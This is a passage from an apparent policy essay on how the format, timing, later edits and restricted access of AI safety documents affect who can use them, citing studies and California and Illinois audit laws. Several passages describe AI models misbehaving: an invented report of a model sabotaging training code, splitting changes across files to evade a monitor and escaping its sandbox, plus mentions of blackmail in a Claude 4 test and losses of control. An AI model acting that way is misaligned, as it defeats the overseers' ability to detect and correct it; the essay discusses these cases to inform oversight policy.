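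Checking whether the document is true is harder still. In the invented example of a model that scores 62% on a biology test, a reader could use an AI tool to find out in seconds that the score is above the developer's danger threshold. Finding out whether an independent laboratory would get the same score would take access to the model and a new test. PASTA has the same limit, because its assessments depended on what the study's participants had written in model cards for their own systems. Shen and colleagues show that no outside test of a model can establish some facts, such as whether people consented to the use of their data or whether the company reported its workers' pay correctly. They suggest that the push to verify such claims may have to come from data workers, suppliers or consumers who know that a published statement is false.

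A tool also cannot supply what the developer left out or kept confidential. Kuehnert and colleagues found that many FactSheets lacked the detail a buyer needed, and summarising them would not add it. A tool can list the missing items and draft a letter asking for them, which would help a town without specialists. The company still decides whether to reply, and it may answer a large customer first.

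Readers also have to trust the tool. A journalist could be sued for publishing an accusation based on an invented quotation, so someone must check the passages that matter. Asking a developer's own model to judge that developer's system card may also create a conflict of interest. Using a competitor's model as well costs little and would probably catch some slanted answers.

Large organisations can use the same tools more effectively. A bank can connect a model to its contracts, incident logs and test results, and have it list the products affected by each new system card. The recruitment company can ask good questions about the card but has little of its own data to compare it with. AI tools should therefore help smaller organisations catch up in reading documentation more than in acting on it.

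Getting an official's attention could also become harder. If anyone can generate a plausible complaint about a safety framework in ten minutes, California's attorney general may receive hundreds without having any more lawyers to assess them. Kwoka described a similar problem with FOIA, where resellers' bulk requests strained agencies' staff and may have delayed other requesters. Officials who can't read every complaint may start with the senders they recognise, which would give a well-known company or campaign group an advantage over a stranger with better evidence.

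## How length, structure and machine-readable data change who can use a release

The format of a release affects how easy it is to use and whose time it saves. A developer could publish the same findings as a 250-page report, a one-page label, a template that every developer fills in the same way, or structured data (a file with named fields that software can read).

In the invented example, a model scored 62% on a biology test, above both the 41% average of thirty virologists and the developer's danger threshold of 55%. An independent laboratory got 64%. The developer has added filters.

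| Form | What the reader sees | Whose costs fall | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long narrative report | Several pages on the test, the virologists, the threshold and the filters | Specialists who want the methods and the doubts | Quick answers and easy comparison |
| One-page label | "Biology: above danger threshold, filters in place, outside check done" | People with a simple decision and little time | The scores, the methods and anything without a box |
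| Standard template | Test, score, human score, threshold, safeguard and checker, always in the same order | Anyone comparing several developers | Findings that nobody foresaw when writing the template |
| Structured data | The same fields in a file, plus the model's mark on every question | People with software and someone who can write a query | Explanation, unless the developer adds it |

A publisher can manipulate all four. For example, a developer can put an awkward result on page 180 of a long report, where only a specialist with a day or two to spare will find it.

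A developer can manipulate a label by moving the threshold. If this developer had set its threshold at 65%, the same scores would have been labeled "below danger threshold". Only someone with the long report could see that the model had beaten the virologists by 21 points and ask why that didn't count as dangerous.

Templates make it easy to fill in a section without saying much. In *RiskRAG*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) examined 450,000 model cards on Hugging Face and found that only 14% mentioned risks. Of those, 96% had risk text identical to that in a set of 2,672 cards. Some copying is reasonable, because a model adapted from another often has the same flaws. But a small firm reading a copied risk section can't tell whether anyone checked that it applies to the model.

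Structured data is probably the hardest format to fake, since anyone can add up the marks and check them against the reported score. A developer could still leave out unfavourable test runs, or use field names that software can't match with a competitor's. Developers also have good reasons to withhold the test questions, because later models might train on them and some questions about dangerous biology shouldn't be public. Readers would then have the marks but couldn't judge how hard the test was.

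### The arithmetic of comparison

Suppose an insurer wants to compare the safety documents of 12 developers. If its analyst compares every document with every other one, she has to make

12 × 11 ÷ 2 = 66 comparisons.

A reader who compares 12 developers' safety documents pair by pair has to make 66 comparisons. She could instead fill in 12 copies of one template with the main facts from each document, then read down the columns. If each comparison or template takes four hours, the first method takes 264 hours and the second takes 48. A thirteenth developer would add 12 comparisons or one more copy of the template.

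The saving depends on the number of developers. With three, both methods take three steps, and with two, the template takes more work. The recruitment company choosing between two or three models therefore benefits from a template only if somebody else has already filled one in.

The figure of 66 also overstates the problem, because a sensible analyst would start her own table after the second or third document. The bigger waste is that every organisation makes the same table. If 30 organisations each fill in a template for 12 documents, they fill in 360 in total, whereas the developers would need to fill in only 12. Developers also know where to find their own information, although readers then have to trust them to report it honestly.

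Existing documents are hard to fit into one table because their section names vary so much. *AI Transparency Atlas*, a December 2025 study, compared the documentation of five frontier models and 100 Hugging Face model cards and found 947 different section names. Usage information appeared under 97 different headings, evaluation information under 52 and licence information under eight.

The Atlas team built a system that automates the copying. It searches public sources for each topic on a list, and three AI models vote on whether the developer covered the topic in detail, only mentioned it or left it out. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3, so at that price our insurer could score 12 for under 75 cents. The team doesn't report how often the AI raters agreed with human raters, so she should check anything important herself.

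Scores for completeness can also mislead. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic reached about 80% in the study, and most providers fell below 60%. Six months later, the Future of Life Institute's experts gave xAI a D for information sharing and an F overall, though their questions differed from the study's. The Atlas team admits that developers might write for the score. Safety evaluation and critical risks make up 45% of it, while hardware, software and energy use together make up 5%, so a developer would lose little by ignoring those last three topics. The system gives more credit for detail than for a passing mention, but it can't verify that the detail is true.

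A shared template doesn't help much if every developer measures something different. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) says social media companies have had this problem for years. Platforms chose what to count and how, so their content moderation reports looked alike but readers couldn't compare them. The EU then specified some of the figures by law. In the first round of reports, X disclosed that it had more than 2,000 moderators whose primary language was English, and no more than two each for Dutch, Italian and Polish. A Dutch journalist could use those numbers without statistical training.

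The equivalent for AI would be for all 12 developers to run the same biology test with the same settings. If they each ran a different test and reported the result as a "biology score", the insurer would get 12 numbers that seem comparable but aren't.

### Empty boxes

A template also can't supply information that developers haven't published. *Evaluation Cards* proposes a format for the information that should accompany a test result, based on interviews with 12 people, including technical evaluators, engineers and policy staff, and a review of 52 papers. It applies the format to about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models.

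In 96.5% of cases, the publisher had left out at least one setting needed to repeat the test, such as the randomness or maximum length of the model's answers. For 180 pairs of a model and a test, both the developer and an outsider had published results. On average, the outsiders had filled in about a sixth of the basic settings and the developers none.

These gaps affect comparisons. For 98% of the pairs, only one party had reported results. When several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5% about half the time. An insurer who sees a five-point difference between two developers may therefore be seeing a difference in settings, and she usually can't check.

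Reports on outside audits have similar gaps. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports by developers and independent evaluators on nine items, from 0 (missing) to 2 (thorough). The average was 0.86. Most reports explained what the evaluators had tested (1.25), but few explained the evaluators' access and resources (0.35) or how they were chosen and paid (0.15). None stated which changes to the model would make the results out of date. The scores measure only openness, so a report could get full marks for admitting that nobody had reviewed the work and explaining why.

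A template makes omissions easier to notice than a long report does. In 250 pages of prose, hardly anyone will see that a sentence about the evaluators' pay is missing, but even a reader with no technical knowledge will see an empty box next to "Who paid the evaluators?" Google DeepMind's four reports in the sample scored between 0.56 and 1.44, which suggests that the company had no fixed list of its own for what to report. Staufer and colleagues warn that full reporting takes time, which could be hard for small evaluation groups.

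### Tests of short and structured formats

Very few studies have given people the same information in two formats and measured what they did with it. In the most useful one, *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) designed a card that summarises the risks and benefits of a particular use of AI, and compared it with a longer report containing the same information. Their 235 participants were developers, compliance experts and members of the American public.

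Each person wrote two short emails, one after reading a card and one after reading a report. Each email argued for or against an invented supermarket system. One system recognised customers' faces at the checkout and the other read number plates in the car park. Two of the researchers graded the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which format the writer had read.

| | Developers | Compliance experts | Public |
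|---|---|---|---|
| People | 65 | 65 | 105 |
| Email quality with the report | 2.17 | 2.31 | 1.91 |
| Email quality with the card | 3.53 | 3.59 | 2.92 |
| Time with the report | 7 min 40 s | 9 min 55 s | 6 min 34 s |
| Time with the card | 6 min 5 s | 7 min 24 s | 5 min 26 s |
| Usability of the report (out of 100) | 59 | 58 | 49 |
| Usability of the card (out of 100) | 67 | 69 | 63 |
| Preferred the card | 58% | 58% | 70% |

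All three groups wrote better emails in less time with the card. The public liked the card most, but developers' emails improved more, widening the quality gap between the two groups from 0.26 to 0.61 even as the usability gap shrank from 10 points to 4. A plausible explanation is that developers already know what a single accuracy figure implies and can build an argument on it. The wider quality gap could also be chance, because individual scores varied by about a point within each group.

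The card had charts, colours and plainer language as well as fewer words, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from length. People finished the whole task within about ten minutes on average, so even the longer report was far shorter than a frontier developer's system card. Some participants thought the card left out too much. One developer suspected there was "something missing in the big picture", and a compliance expert preferred the report because it allowed a thorough analysis. Bogucka and colleagues also cite a study in which non-experts found short model cards easier to understand than long ones but trusted the AI slightly less after reading the short ones.

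Rao and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different format. Their tool drafts a structured report that ranks a model's risks, links each one to particular uses and suggests ways to reduce it. They asked 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals to choose between two AI models and explain their choice, using either this report or the risk sections of the original model cards. Developers and designers gave clearly better explanations with the new report. Media professionals' explanations also improved, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. Still, 70% of media professionals preferred the new report, compared with 58% of developers.

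Three researchers worked on both studies, so the studies aren't fully independent. Rao and colleagues also changed the report's content as well as its layout. In an earlier test with 50 developers, the new report's biggest advantages were that it covered a wider range of risks and gave clearer advice on reducing them. It wasn't reliably easier to understand, so better information may have mattered more than better presentation.

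Developers and media professionals became less confident in their choice of model after reading about its risks. That may be good if it makes them choose more carefully.

*AI Cards* (Golpayegani, Hupont and colleagues, 2024) proposes another format for the high-risk systems that the EU's AI Act regulates, pairing a visual summary with a data file. Its example is an invented tool that watches students during online exams. The summary gives an overview of the risks, while the file can hold details, such as the tool raising more false alarms for students who wear glasses. A regulator with hundreds of these files could use a computer to list every system with no safeguard against discrimination, instead of spending weeks reading them.

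Golpayegani and colleagues asked 23 master's students in law, data and privacy for their opinion of the format after a presentation. The students gave it a usability score of 66, about the same as Bogucka's card got from people who had used it. They leaned slightly towards thinking people would need technical help with it, and four saw no value in it for communicating with the public. Nobody has yet shown that such files help a regulator, or anyone else, make better decisions.

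### Restaurant grades reconsidered

The best-known evidence for Los Angeles County's restaurant grades, the standard example of a simple label that works, has weakened. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, credited the grades, introduced in 1998, with a 20% fall in hospital stays for food-related illness. According to *The False Promise of Simple Information Disclosure*, this result influenced many policy reforms and persuaded even sceptics that simple disclosure works.

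Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, repeated the analysis with more hospital data and new records of reported illnesses, and the 20% fall did not hold up. They point out that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state. If it was fading as the grades appeared, illness in Los Angeles would have dropped compared with northern California even without the grades.

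Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their original conclusion in a reply under the same title. But they acknowledged that the fall in illness, though marked compared with central and northern California, was not significant compared with the rest of southern California. Neighbouring counties seem the fairer comparison because they would have shared an outbreak, so the health benefit now looks doubtful.

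The share of restaurants with an A rose from 58% when grading began to 83% in 2003, according to the Transparency Policy Project, which studies disclosure schemes. Kitchens may have become cleaner, or inspectors may have become more generous to restaurants just below the cutoff for an A. AI developers would have the same incentive to land just on the passing side of a threshold, and they often set the threshold themselves.

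Window signs are cheap, but the county needed about 75,000 inspections in 2003 to decide what to write on them. Without inspectors, an AI safety label would only be the developer's own opinion. The proposed "AI Model Facts" label avoids this problem only by leaving out safety results.

Labels also work less well when companies can decline to show them. Maricopa County in Arizona made its hygiene grades voluntary in 2011, and Bederson, Jin and colleagues (2016) found in *Incomplete Disclosure* that only 58% of later inspections led to an online grade. A voluntary AI label would probably have the same problem, and a buyer might not know whether a missing label meant a bad result or a developer that hadn't bothered to show one.

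### Machine-readable company accounts

The best evidence on structured data comes from the stock market. Between 2009 and 2011 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) phased in a rule requiring companies to file their accounts in a format called XBRL. Companies tag each figure using a dictionary of more than 15,000 standard items, so a program can find the same item in thousands of filings. The SEC hoped this would help smaller investors compete with larger ones.

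Some of them did catch up. *Leveling the playing field between large and small institutions* (Bhattacharya, Cho and Kim, 2018) compares the trading of 982 investment institutions before and after the rule. After it, small institutions traded more and reacted faster when companies filed annual reports, relative to large ones. They also got better at picking stocks, and gained most from complex reports. Large institutions had less to gain because some, such as Morgan Stanley, had already built their own systems for turning accounts into data, and many had private sources of information.

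For individual investors, by contrast, the information gap with institutions seems to have widened at first, according to earlier research cited by Bhattacharya and colleagues. In the first year, the difference between buying and selling prices grew around the filings of companies that had adopted the format, a sign that dealers feared trading against better-informed people. Trading also fell, especially small trades. These effects may have faded later.

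The early files were hard to use. Bhattacharya and colleagues report that about a quarter of the first filings contained errors, and that 40% of the tags companies had invented in one sample were unnecessary because the dictionary already had an equivalent. Professionals could spot and correct these problems, but people investing their own savings usually couldn't. Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that people needed a minimum level of financial and technical skill to benefit.

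Other studies disagree about the overall effect. *Releasing Information in XBRL* found that the gap between buying and selling prices fell for early American adopters, and that results depended on company size. *The Impact of XBRL Adoption* (Bai, Sakaue and Takeda, 2014) found signs that investors were better informed in Japan, where thousands of companies switched at once. Since 2018 the SEC has required a version that puts the tagged data inside the readable report. According to the American Accounting Association's *Initial Evidence on the Market Impact of the iXBRL Adoption*, share prices then reflected financial information faster, though this doesn't show which investors gained.

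Companies also changed what they published. Blankespoor (2012), in *The Impact of Investor Information Processing Costs on Firm Disclosure Choice*, found that they put more figures in their footnotes once they had to tag those figures in detail, although the rule hadn't changed what they had to disclose. Perhaps they thought the extra figures were worth publishing once investors could easily process them. AI developers might respond the same way, or they might become more cautious if anyone could search their results for contradictions.

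If AI documentation followed this pattern, structured data would first narrow the gap between large organisations and medium-sized ones. A university group, a small insurer or a watchdog with one good programmer could do analyses that only banks and rival developers can afford today. The recruitment company, like the individual investor, would gain little until somebody built a website or tool that used the data.

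The AI case looks better for two reasons. People who can't program can now ask an AI model to search a data file, which nobody could do in 2009, so the minimum skill needed is probably lower. Investors also trade against each other, so one investor's better information can cost another money, which is rarely true of people reading a system card.

### One format or several

A single standard format makes releases easier to compare and missing information easier to see. It is also easier to enforce, because a developer that publishes both a reassuring label and a worrying report could cite whichever suited it in a dispute. Filling in one form also costs a company less than writing separate versions for regulators, customers and the public.

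But readers make different decisions. Staufer and colleagues interviewed ten experts on AI evaluation and heard that auditors used evaluation reports more than policymakers, who often read them only at a high level because they lack time and technical knowledge. Four of the ten thought it would be valuable to prioritise the contents for each group of readers. The survey by Smith and colleagues suggested that most ordinary users want something different from both groups.

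A standard format can also miss the most important finding. A template from 2022 would have had no field for the blackmail in Anthropic's test of Claude 4, which legislators learned about because the company had room to describe it in prose. Long reports make it hard to compare 12 developers, but they are a good way to publish unexpected findings.

The sensible compromise is to present one set of facts in several views, as *Evaluation Cards* already does. When a developer hasn't published its test settings, the research view lists the missing ones by name, and the summary view includes the sentence "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." All the policy staff interviewed wanted clear takeaways like this. The format gives no grades, so readers judge for themselves.

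This arrangement works only if the developer doesn't write the summary separately. Software or an independent group should produce it from the same record, so that nobody can improve the summary without changing the underlying facts. The record also needs a free-text field for results that don't fit the other fields, and a link to the full report.

Illinois requires machine-readable risk summaries, but software will be able to compare them only if their fields mean the same thing. If each developer designs its own fields, the state could receive several files that software can read and still have to match them by hand. Someone other than the developers should therefore choose the fields.

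A short list of core fields would be enough to start with. *AI Transparency Atlas* proposes 20 to 30, including intended uses, the exact names of the main tests and known risks. Thirty fields for each of 12 developers would make 360 entries. At six minutes each, one person could check them all against the original documents in 36 hours, about a week's work, and publish the corrected table for everyone else.

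## How timing, later edits and restricted access change who can use a release

Even a well-organised document is of little use to someone who gets it after making the decision it should inform. If the recruitment company signs a year's contract on launch day, it can't do much with a safety report that arrives three weeks later, as Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Developers can also change a document after publishing it, or show the full text to only a few readers.

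### Before release, with it or weeks later

Nobody appears to have measured how the timing of a safety document affects what readers do with it, so the table is based on reasoning about which decisions each reader can still make.

| Reader | Document arrives before release | Arrives with the release | Arrives weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator or public testing institute | Ask for tests, safeguards or more time | Start asking questions | Investigate, fine or sue |
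| Downstream developer | Plan its own tests and delay signing a contract | Choose between models | Add safeguards, or pay to switch |
| Journalist or watchdog | Question the company while it can still change its plans | Include safety in the launch coverage | Write a follow-up, or complain about the delay |

Late documentation probably hurts small firms the most. Once the recruitment company has built its product on a model, it has to rewrite its prompts and repeat its tests to switch to another. Regulators are affected least because they can still fine a developer long after a release.

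Publishing on launch day also favours large teams. Ten people can divide up a 250-page system card and finish in 75 minutes, while a journalist working alone needs a day and a half, by which time her editor has run the launch story. An AI model would save her most of that time. If developers published the card a week before release, she would have time to read it before launch. But competitors would learn the release date, and the card might not match the final model if the developer was still changing it. Early publication is still practical. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Anthropic published detailed test results for its Mythos model, including a large jump in hacking ability, before releasing it.

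Some information would be useful even earlier. Sixteen companies promised at the Seoul summit in 2024 to assess risks "before and during training" where appropriate. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, lists what they could disclose before a large training run. The list includes the run's expected dates and computing power, the model's expected abilities, whether it might approach a danger threshold, and which outside groups will test it and for how many weeks.

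Testers could then have staff ready when training ends. Officials could also compare the figures, because a model's abilities depend roughly on the computing power and data used to train it. They could ask a company to explain why it forecast a weak model from an enormous training run. A promise about testing is even easier to check. If a company announced six weeks of outside testing and its system card later reported four days, a reader with no technical knowledge could ask why.

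Belfield would give some of this information only to governments. For example, a company could tell the public that its security is good enough to meet its commitments, but tell only officials which measures it has taken. For dates, computing power and expected abilities, he weighs the public benefit against commercial sensitivity without reaching a conclusion. These cases are harder because a rival could use a training schedule to time its own launch.

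A model that a company uses only internally has no release date to tie a document to. The paper on internal deployments suggests reporting test results after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. Auditors and regulators could learn immediately how the internal model relates to the company's public ones, and everyone else could learn this after a short delay.

### Changes that developers don't announce

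*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how often developers change their safety frameworks without telling readers. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the frameworks of twelve developers (43 files) and whatever each company had published about its revisions. Seven companies had issued more than one version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments through them.

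A change counted as material if it altered what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how binding it is, what the company discloses or what happens as a result. Zhu asked whether someone reading only the company's account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account, and the four that didn't were all by xAI.

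| What the company's account revealed | Material changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The change, or its general type, and its direction | 140 | 36% |
| The subject, but not what changed or in which direction | 134 | 34% |
| Nothing | 118 | 30% |

Zhu calls the share of material changes that the account doesn't identify the silent revision rate, and gives it in two forms:

strict rate = (118 + 134) ÷ 392 = 64%

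lenient rate = 118 ÷ 392 = 30%

Of 306 material changes to existing commitments across all twelve pairs, 230 (75%) loosened the frameworks by weakening a commitment, removing it or moving it to another document. On the strict measure, companies left 70% of these changes unidentified, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. On the lenient measure, the rates were nearly equal (33% and 30%). Companies therefore seem to mention both kinds of change about equally often, but describe the loosening more vaguely.

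Anthropic's first framework committed it to pause training or delay release if its safety procedures fell behind. The second version allowed interim measures instead, and Zhu found no mention of this in the company's account. Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions while removing a figure, a doubling of the pace of AI progress, from one of its danger thresholds. OpenAI dropped a promise to keep enabling outside research and government access, leaving only a discretionary clause about outside evaluation, and did not mention this in any of the twelve items in its change log. Meta was more open, recording in its log that its response to a high-risk model had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

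Readers can't judge a company's reason for changing a commitment if they don't know about the change. A weaker commitment isn't always worse, since the company may have dropped a promise that turned out to be impractical, and Zhu draws no conclusion about motives.

The strict rate of 64% is more reliable than the lenient rate of 30%. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped with the first round of coding. When Zhu and further runs of Claude rechecked the disputed cases, the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, but the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%. Counting by section instead of by individual commitment lowers the strict rate to 49%. No second person coded the changes independently, and using Claude is slightly awkward because 165 of the 392 changes came from Anthropic's own framework. The data are public, so readers can recode them.

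Current law does little to help readers see what changed in a safety framework. SB 53 requires a company to publish a materially changed framework with a justification, and the EU's Code of Practice requires a change log that explains how and why the framework changed. A company can satisfy both with a sentence such as "we made our safeguards less prescriptive". Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and its direction. A redline, a copy with every edit marked, would do this.

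Anthropic has published redlines for five revisions of its framework, but not for the largest, version 3.0, in which, by the strict measure, 58 of 86 material changes were silent. Zhu checked one of the redlined revisions in full. The redline showed all five material changes, but the company's prose summaries did not identify two of them.

A redline, which marks every edit to a document, mainly helps specialists when published alone, because it marks punctuation fixes and dropped commitments in the same way. A list of substantive changes would be more useful to a purchasing manager or legislator's assistant, who could read it in a few minutes. Publishing both would let specialists check the list for other readers.

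### Proving what an earlier version contained

Anyone with two versions of a framework can now ask an AI model to compare them, so the difficulty is often getting the old one. Companies replaced nine of the files in Zhu's collection without changing the version label. Most of the edits were trivial, but in March 2025 Meta narrowed its framework from models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones to only those that exceed them. Two people who downloaded "version 1.1" a month apart could therefore have copies that cover different models.

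Readers can use an independent archive, such as the Internet Archive, to show which text was public on a particular date. A change log shows that the company acknowledged an edit, which makes it hard to dismiss the edit later as a misreading. A stable web address for each version lets anyone checking a complaint read the same text that the complaint's writer cited.

Readers can't check whether a change log is complete without the earlier versions of the document. Anthropic published a change log for its Frontier Compliance Framework, but Zhu couldn't find the three earlier versions on the company's portal.

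Later edits matter most in a legal dispute, because a watchdog that accuses a company of breaking its framework has to show which version applied when the company released the model. The watchdog can't demand the old file from the company, as the state could. The Midas Project runs a tracker that logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones, so other groups don't have to watch every page. A small firm can protect itself more simply by saving a dated copy of the model's documentation on the day it signs a contract.

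### Who receives the full version

Developers can also restrict who sees a document. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a four-level disclosure ladder.

| Level | What outsiders receive |
|---|---|
| Public | Code, data where the law allows, the test procedure, overall results and a summary of the uncertainties |
| Public with redactions | The same, without dangerous prompts, model weights or details of attacks, and with a recorded reason |
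| Controlled access | The sensitive material, but only for vetted outsiders who accept conditions on its use |
| Delayed release | A notice now that the material exists and why it is restricted, and the material itself later |

Navaie wrote the ladder for research papers, but companies' filings under the new laws fit it fairly well. A redacted framework on a company's website belongs on the second level, and a model report to the EU's AI Office is a form of controlled access. The ladder is meant to separate evidence about safety from information that would help someone copy or misuse a model. Drug companies similarly publish the design of their trials and the side effects they found, but not how to make the drug.

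Preventing misuse is the best reason for restricting a document. A detailed account of how a company monitors its models could help an attacker evade the monitoring, and the paper on internal deployments points out that a misaligned model could use it too. Companies also have trade secrets to protect. If a developer disclosed how much computing power it devotes to an unreleased model, competitors might learn its plans and speed up their own work.

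A third reason to restrict access is that a company may admit to a regulator a problem it wouldn't publish on its website, where a plaintiff's lawyer could find it. OpenAI told California's attorney general about far more losses of control than it had disclosed publicly, but it did so during an investigation, so confidentiality alone may not make a company forthcoming.

The main objection to restricted access is that it gives insiders more power. The developer often chooses who gets the full text, and an evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to soften criticism. Outsiders have to trust people whose evidence they can't see.

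Navaie proposes making each restriction open to challenge. A committee would record who might misuse the material, how likely and serious the harm would be, whether redaction or controlled access would be enough, which level applies, and when to reconsider. A public log would name the members who signed the decision and the kinds of material they withheld. Anyone could appeal, and at least half of the members hearing the appeal would be new to the case. This would make it harder to restrict a result just because it is embarrassing. But the original committee would still include the lead researcher, and a company's own safety team could sometimes replace the outside expert, so insiders would keep a good deal of influence.

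The paper on internal deployments proposes giving trusted outsiders more detail than the public. The public would learn roughly what a company uses its internal models for, such as coding or producing training data, and which safeguards it applies. Trusted outsiders would also learn exactly where the models work in the training process and how much they do without supervision. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which followed a workshop with 22 experts, also calls for tiered disclosure.

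### An invented report in three versions

Suppose a developer writes a report on a model that its engineers use to write training code. The report and its numbers are invented. It makes four claims:

1. A monitoring program caught 46 of the 50 acts of sabotage that testers staged.
2. An engineer reviews every change to the training code.
3. The model left its sandbox three times in the last quarter.
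4. The remaining risk is low.

The developer's safety framework promises that its monitoring will catch at least 95% of staged sabotage.

The full version, for a regulator or auditor, includes the test transcripts, review records and computer logs. The redacted version, for the company's website, keeps the four claims but hides how the model got past the monitor and which systems it reached. The public summary reads: "We tested our monitoring extensively. A small number of incidents occurred, and we consider the remaining risk low."

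| Claim | Full version | Redacted version | Public summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor caught 46 of 50 | Reread the transcripts or repeat the test | Compare 92% with the promised 95% | Nothing to compare |
| An engineer reviews every change | Compare the review records with the code | Only ask the company or its employees | Claim missing |
| Three escapes | Look for others in the logs | Compare with outside reports and the previous quarter | Only contradict it by finding many more |
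| Remaining risk is low | Examine the reasoning and the evidence | See whether it fits the published numbers | Nothing to examine |

A watchdog could use the redacted version, but not the summary of the same report, to show that the monitoring missed its target. Publishing "46 of 50" would be almost no help to an attacker, but the method behind the four failures might be useful to one. Developers should therefore normally redact the methods and keep the numbers.

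Only readers of the full version could tell how serious the failures were. For example, if the model had split the harmful change across several files in all four cases, a model that always did so might never be caught, and the 92% would be far too reassuring. Even readers of the full version couldn't learn from it about an escape that the company's logs missed.

Regulators don't always get the full version either. The internal-risk summaries that California's Office of Emergency Services receives might be close to the vaguest of the three.

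### Outside auditors as substitute readers

An auditor with full access could check a report for everyone who can't see it. The paper on internal deployments describes a case where access made a difference. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses that nobody could have found by reading a system card.

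California's governor signed two laws on outside auditors on 9 September 2026. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of them, AB 1405, told CBS News that the public can't expect industry to "grade its own homework". Her law, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. From January 2029, only auditors on a state register may sell these audits. They must report their results and the basis for them, how to fix any problems, and whether the company followed its own safety rules. They must also identify anything they didn't assess and any important gaps in access.

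That report would be very useful to outsiders, but the law only requires the auditor to give it to the audited company, and no one has to publish it.

The other law, SB 813, creates a higher tier of auditors, called independent verification organisations, which the state will designate for their expertise in assessing AI risks. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), they must send the state and the legislature a yearly report on their methods and any relevant changes in their funding, and explain any redactions. The report doesn't have to include what they found at particular companies. Audits are voluntary, as amendments in August made clear. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed those amendments and prefers tools such as companies' own impact assessments.

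If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under SB 813's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A company can therefore present a favourable audit in court, and it has a strong incentive not to disclose an unfavourable one. Auditors under AB 1405 must keep their records for ten years, so a determined plaintiff might still get them, but a customer choosing a supplier wouldn't have access.

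The audited company can pay the auditor, which raises concerns about independence. SB 813 forbids payment that depends on the result, and AB 1405 bars auditors from assessing their own work or a company in which they have a conflicting interest. Neither rule stops a company from hiring a more lenient firm next time. An earlier draft of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the final law bars this only during the audit.

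Auditors can therefore do only part of other readers' work. They have the access and expertise to check a company's claims, but they check compliance with state law, so the recruitment company would still have to test for itself whether a model treats older applicants fairly. Auditors also have no power to make a company fix what they find, so their findings have to reach someone with that power.

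Illinois handles this better by requiring companies to publish a summary and a redacted copy of each yearly audit. California could do the same, or at least require companies to publish the auditor's list of gaps in access. The list would probably be a page or two long, and readers would know which of the company's claims nobody outside it had checked.

On 18 September Governor Newsom ordered earlier deadlines for both laws. California must now publish its criteria for verification organisations by May 2027 and open the register of auditors by December 2027, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Newsom also asked experts to consider placing verifiers inside AI companies to check the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that state law requires, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom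 Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*.

The resulting recommendations, which Newsom released on 18 November, would make independent testing compulsory throughout a model's training, development and use, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). They would also have the state, rather than the companies, set the minimum standards. These are proposals, and the legislature would still have to decide who sees the results. If the testers report only to the companies and the state, small developers and watchdogs will know that the models were tested but not what the results were.
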